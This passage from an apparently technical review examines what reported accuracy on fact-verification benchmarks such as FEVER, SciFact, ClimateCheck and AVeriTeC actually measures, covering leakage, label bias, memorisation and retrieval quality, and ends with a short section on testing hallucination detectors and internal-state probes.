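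The high scores without evidence are also doubtful. The paper lists 3,199 ClimateCheck claims, but the whole dataset has only 958, so these must be claim-abstract pairs, with an average of at least three abstracts per claim. If the team split the pairs at random, most test claims also appeared in the training data with other abstracts, and a model could learn each claim's usual label. Calamai and colleagues had found this flaw in an earlier split of Climate-FEVER.

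Llama was not trained on ClimateCheck, so it could not benefit from such a leak. Given only the claim, it scored 45% to 47%, well above random guessing but far below the trained models' 57% to 61%. The wording of the claims, or Llama's knowledge of the climate, is therefore probably enough to predict some of the answers, and repeated claims may explain much of the gap between Llama and the trained models.

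### How much did evidence help?

The next table gives Llama's accuracy with and without retrieved evidence, and how many points the models gained when gold evidence replaced retrieved evidence.

| | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, claim only | 46.0% | 39.0% | 52.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 8B, retrieved evidence | 46.3% | 42.9% | 28.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 8B, further gain from gold evidence | +19 | +20 | +14 | +16 |
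| Llama 70B, claim only | 47.0% | 24.0% | 53.9% | 64.0% |
| Llama 70B, retrieved evidence | 47.3% | 44.2% | 34.5% | 70.8% |
| Llama 70B, further gain from gold evidence | +18 | +22 | +15 | +14 |

Retrieved evidence helped on AVeriTeC, made no difference on SciFact and lowered accuracy on ClimateCheck by 19 to 24 points. On Climate-FEVER, evidence raised Llama 70B's score by 20 points because it corrected a bias in the model's answers. Without evidence, the model answered REFUTED for more than 85% of the claims, although fewer than 20% have that label. Usmanova and colleagues think it tends to treat any claim about the climate as false. Even with evidence, the model scored only about as high as a program that always answers SUPPORTED.

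The loss on ClimateCheck may be partly an artefact, because the rows with and without evidence may cover different sets of pairs. Llama's scores without evidence correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 605, but its scores with evidence fit a total of 142 and not 605. The team ignored retrieved abstracts that annotators had not judged, which could explain the smaller total.

The search results explain why evidence made so little difference on SciFact. This table shows the share of relevant documents among the first five results. The last row gives the average word overlap between a claim and its gold evidence, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that occur in either.

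| | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 21.7% | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| BM25 | 21.3% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| SANCTUARY | 65.0% | 19.3% | 11.6% |
| CTU AIC | 73.1% | 24.3% | 10.2% |
| Word overlap | 8.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

ClimateCheck has the least overlap, as expected, since its claims resemble social media posts and its evidence consists of scientific abstracts. But overlap alone is a poor predictor of search performance. Climate-FEVER has the most overlap, yet every method found far less of its evidence than of SciFact's.

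BM25's result on SciFact is suspiciously low. Thakur and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.665 for BM25 on the same 5,183 abstracts, while Usmanova and colleagues report 0.211. Their TF-IDF search found 22% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, 49% in ten and 81% in twenty. Putting the same twenty abstracts in random order would have given about 20%, 40% and 81%. The ranking was probably faulty, so Llama's tiny gain from evidence on SciFact is a poor guide to how much an ordinary keyword search would help it.

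The gains from gold evidence may be too high for another reason. The team defined gold evidence as passages that annotators had marked as supporting or refuting a claim, but NEI claims in SciFact and Climate-FEVER have no such passages. If the models received an empty field for these claims, that would have revealed the label, as it did in Kumar's conversion of SciFact. NEI claims make up more than a third of SciFact's development set.

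### A frontier model with and without evidence

In an appendix, Usmanova and colleagues repeat the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, on 63 AVeriTeC claims and 55 ClimateCheck claims. They did not run it on SciFact or Climate-FEVER. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the evidence. In one version, the model could request a second search if it classified the first three passages as insufficient. It did so for 16 of the AVeriTeC claims and 17 of the ClimateCheck claims.

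| Evidence | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from one TF-IDF search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Second search on request | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

With retrieved passages, the model gave 27 fewer correct answers on AVeriTeC and five fewer on ClimateCheck, though the ClimateCheck difference could be chance. With gold evidence, it gave four more correct answers on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck than with no evidence.

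Usmanova and colleagues argue that the 49-point gap between scores with gold and retrieved evidence on AVeriTeC cannot come from the model's reasoning, because the model was the same in both cases. The gap shows that the search supplied poor evidence. But Llama 70B, a much older model, scored 70.8% on AVeriTeC with evidence from a similar keyword search, and it is unlikely to have made better use of weak passages.

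A more plausible explanation for Claude's lower score is that it followed the instructions more strictly. A model given three irrelevant passages should answer that there is not enough evidence, but the scoring counts this as an error if the claim's official label is REFUTED. Llama rarely chose the two unusual labels correctly, and it never got a "conflicting evidence" claim right when it had evidence. A model that leans towards REFUTED does well on this dataset because about 60% of the claims have that label. The paper doesn't break down Claude's answers by label, so this explanation remains a guess.

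### What "accuracy on FEVER" can mean

*I Know What I Don't Know* (Alege, 2026) is the source of the 99.9% figure. It presents a method for combining several uncertain pieces of evidence. The method turns each piece into a range of positions in a numerical space, converts that range into a probability for each label, and combines the probabilities. The classifier trained on about 145,000 FEVER claims. Every claim came with evidence, so the classifier did not have to search for it. Its best accuracy was 99.9% on the validation claims, which were used to choose between versions, and 99.7% on 1,800 test claims. Another passage in the paper gives 92.3% for FEVER.

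A score of 99.9% is higher than one would expect from a system that reads the evidence correctly, because such a system would lose points by disagreeing with wrong labels. FEVER's makers found that about 1.8% of the labels in their review were wrong. Alege attributes the score to FEVER's clean evidence and strong signals in the text. A simple average of the probabilities scored 99.7%, but BERT reached 95.2% on the same data.

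Another possibility is that the prepared data made some of the labels easy to guess. FEVER itself records no evidence for NEI claims, but Alege's version includes some. One example pairs the claim that South Korea has "a highly educated white collar workforce" with a sentence about the country's population density. If the added sentences were all as irrelevant as this one, a classifier could recognise NEI claims without much understanding. That would not explain the near-perfect results on the other two labels.

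The 44% is Llama 3.3 70B's score in the same paper, in which Alege gave FEVER claims and evidence to four language models without training them on the task. GPT-OSS-120B scored 54%, Kimi-K2 56% and Qwen3-32B 62%. All four scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 claims, as in the paper's main experiment with these models. Two failed baselines had an accuracy of 50.2% and a macro-F1 of about 0.22, which shows that one label covers half of the full test set. Llama's score is therefore lower than a program would get on the full set by always giving that label.

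The format of the task may explain the poor performance. To fit FEVER into a system designed for assessing companies' tax compliance, Alege renamed SUPPORTED to "high" compliance, REFUTED to "low" and NEI to "medium". If the language models had to answer with these labels, they had to guess that "medium" meant a lack of evidence. The result is a poor measure of what such models can do with FEVER claims. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model with only 9 billion parameters got 81% right when it searched a small collection of annotated evidence.

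These are some of the tests that all go by the name of accuracy on FEVER:

| Accuracy | Model | Trained on FEVER? | Evidence | Labels | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | Alege's classifier | Yes | Supplied | Three | 1,800, half with the same label |
| 96.2% | Llama 3.1 8B (Deng and colleagues) | Yes | Supplied | Two | SUPPORTED and REFUTED only |
| 80.2% | BEVERS | Yes | Searched for in 5.4 million pages | Three | 19,998 with hidden labels |
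| 62–66% | Qwen, 9 billion parameters (Pavlíček and colleagues) | No | Searched for in 5.4 million pages | Three | 100 |
| 61.7% | BERT (Schuster and colleagues) | Yes | None | Three | Development set |
| 44–62% | Four open models (Alege) | No | Supplied | Three | Probably 50 |

BEVERS had the most demanding test of the six because it searched the full corpus, the three labels were equally common, and it could not have had access to the answers. Its 80.2% may well reflect a better system than the two higher scores do.

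Scores on the other two datasets also need careful interpretation. Llama3-8B's scores of just over 50% in Strong and colleagues' tests are macro-F1. GPT-4o-mini matched 63% of Climate-FEVER labels in Calamai and colleagues' review, but those labels were for single sentences. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### What the models already know

The training text of large language models almost certainly includes Wikipedia and many research abstracts. The datasets have been public for years, so their labels may be in the training text too. This overlap can raise a model's score. A model may be able to judge "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" without any evidence, using facts it learned in training. It may also have been trained on the fact-check or abstract that settles a claim, or have memorised the dataset's labels.

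Knowing the facts is useful in a real fact-checking tool, but FEVER is meant to test whether a model can judge a claim from the evidence, and a model that answers from memory skips that step. Memorising the labels is worse because it only helps on the test. Hidden labels, such as those of FEVER's shared task and SciFact's test set, protect well against this memorisation, but they don't stop a model from answering with facts it already knows.

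Usmanova and colleagues' results on SciFact help to separate knowledge from clues in the wording. Their published scores imply the following numbers of correct answers from the claim alone:

| | SUPPORTED (124 claims) | REFUTED (64) | NOINFO (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF), trained on SciFact | 44 | 13 | 71 |
| Llama 70B, not trained on SciFact | 105 | 27 | 9 |

Logistic regression and Llama 70B have similar overall accuracy, 42.7% and 47.0%, but for opposite reasons. Logistic regression, which has no knowledge of biology, learned which words tend to occur in claims that the cited abstract neither supports nor refutes, but it was poor at telling true claims from false ones. Llama 70B nearly always labelled claims as supported or refuted. It was right on 132 of the 188 claims that have evidence, or 70%, compared with 66% for always answering SUPPORTED, so its knowledge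 of medicine helped a little.

Llama could not identify NOINFO claims from world knowledge alone, because that label depends on what a particular abstract contains. Tests with only two labels are therefore the easiest to answer from memory. Deng and colleagues' model scored 96.2% on a two-label test from FEVER, and it seldom changed its answer when they removed the evidence it had cited.

Claude Opus 4.8's result on AVeriTeC suggests a stronger effect. Its accuracy without evidence was 81.0%, about 20 points above the share of refuted claims in the dataset, and its macro-F1 was 69.0%. If the sample contained all four labels, the model must have had an average F1 of at least 0.38 on the two rare ones, even if it was perfect on the others:

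(4 × 0.69 − 2) / 2 = 0.38

In the main study, no method scored above 0.27 on either rare label in AVeriTeC, with or without evidence. A model seems unlikely to be able to tell from a claim alone that a fact-checker had found conflicting evidence. The model may remember the fact-checkers' articles or the dataset itself. But the sample has only 63 claims, few of which can have had a rare label, so a handful of lucky guesses would have a similar effect. The experiment has no control that separates memory from good judgement about which claims sound plausible.

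One possible control for memorisation is to use claims newer than the model. Cao and colleagues did this for image claims in 2026 and found no sign that memory had helped, though they had only 22 recent claims. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) instead chose two small models that were older than the dataset. These models could not have memorised the dataset's labels, but they may have memorised the fact-checking articles behind it, which could have been online for years.

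Another control changes the evidence to see whether the answer changes. Shah took 190 English claims, nearly all of them false, and gave the models a fact-checker's article for each, from which a language model had removed any statement of the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B answered REFUTED for 80.0% of the claims. When Shah had details altered in 70% of the most relevant sentences, so that they no longer matched the original article, the share of REFUTED answers fell to 16.8%.

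Shah presents this fall as a failure of robustness, which it is for a tool that may encounter doctored sources. By FEVER's standard it is closer to a success, because the model changed its answer when the evidence no longer refuted the claims in the same way. If Llama 8B had been relying mainly on memory, altering the article would have had little effect. Larger models memorize more, so the result may not hold for them.

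### Is the search or the verdict to blame?

Usmanova and colleagues call retrieval the "primary bottleneck" because giving Llama the gold evidence raised its accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Pavlíček and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since the model got many claims in their small collections wrong even though it had received all the evidence.

Both findings can be true, and the first study contains signs of the second. Adding the gain from gold evidence to Llama 70B's score with BM25 gives an estimate of its accuracy with the right evidence, though a rough one because the team measured the gain against TF-IDF, not BM25.

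| | Retrieved evidence | Estimate with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 71% | 85% |
| Climate-FEVER | 44% | 66% |
| SciFact | 47% | 65% |
| ClimateCheck | 35% | 50% |

Even with the right evidence, the model would get about a third of the claims wrong on SciFact and Climate-FEVER. On ClimateCheck, its estimated accuracy with the right evidence is lower than the 53.9% it achieved without any, so poor search cannot fully explain why evidence seemed to lower its accuracy there.

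Finding the evidence is a larger problem than labelling the claim when the claim comes from outside the corpus and nobody has made the evidence easy to find. With AVeriTeC's web archives, for example, Pavlíček and colleagues' model rarely received all the cited pages. Evidence is easier to find in FEVER because its claims include the title of the page they came from. BEVERS seldom missed the evidence but still mislabelled about a fifth of the test claims, so a better search could have corrected few of those errors.

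Scores with gold evidence also overstate what a better search could achieve on AVeriTeC, because annotators wrote that evidence with the verdict in mind. Even a perfect search would return ordinary web pages, which are harder to interpret.

On other datasets, models often fail even when they have the relevant article. Given the same fact-checkers' articles with which Llama 8B reached 80.0%, Qwen 2.5 7B answered REFUTED for only 58.4% of Shah's English claims. On Romanian claims and articles, the figures were 17.9% for Llama and 34.2% for Qwen. When the Romanian material was machine-translated into English, Llama's figure rose to 50.5%. Llama had the relevant article in both cases, so its weak command of Romanian must account for much of the difference.

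Conflicting evidence is also difficult. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 33,686 posts from the social network X that had opposing Community Notes, which are short user comments that call a post misleading or defend it. Given a post and its notes, a system had to decide whether the post was supported or refuted. The paper's own method scores each note for quality, adds up the scores on each side and checks any verdict of "supported" a second time. It was correct for 86.0% of the posts, but always answering "refuted" would have been correct for 81.5%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on refuted posts, was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

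Some of the remaining errors reflect wrong or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 wrong answers from their four datasets and had two Claude models classify them. Both marked 38% as wrong labels or debatable cases, although they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). The dispute was usually over whether partial counter-evidence makes a claim REFUTED or NEI. This is a weak check, since language models may share the same misreadings, but people who reviewed Climate-FEVER had found the same kind of dispute. The team suggests ignoring differences of less than five points between systems on these datasets, which would remove most of the ranking on Climate-FEVER.

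### Testing detectors and probes

Researchers also use fact-verification data to test tools that monitor language models. A hallucination detector checks whether sources support a model's statements, and FEVER's claims come with evidence and a label showing what it should find. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, used them to test a score that penalizes a text for contradicted statements. Removing the penalty raised the average score by 0.058 in a test on 1,000 claims. In another test on 200 claims, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, 100 outputs passed as well supported, but only 18 passed when the score treated statements that add a compatible point of view as unsupported. Kamelhar works at Oracle and ran the tests on the company's products. Fact-verification data can also test probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models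 Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict Llama 3.1 8B's answer before the model wrote any reasoning. When a probe was confident enough, its prediction replaced the written answer. Across 27 datasets, some of them for fact verification, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.
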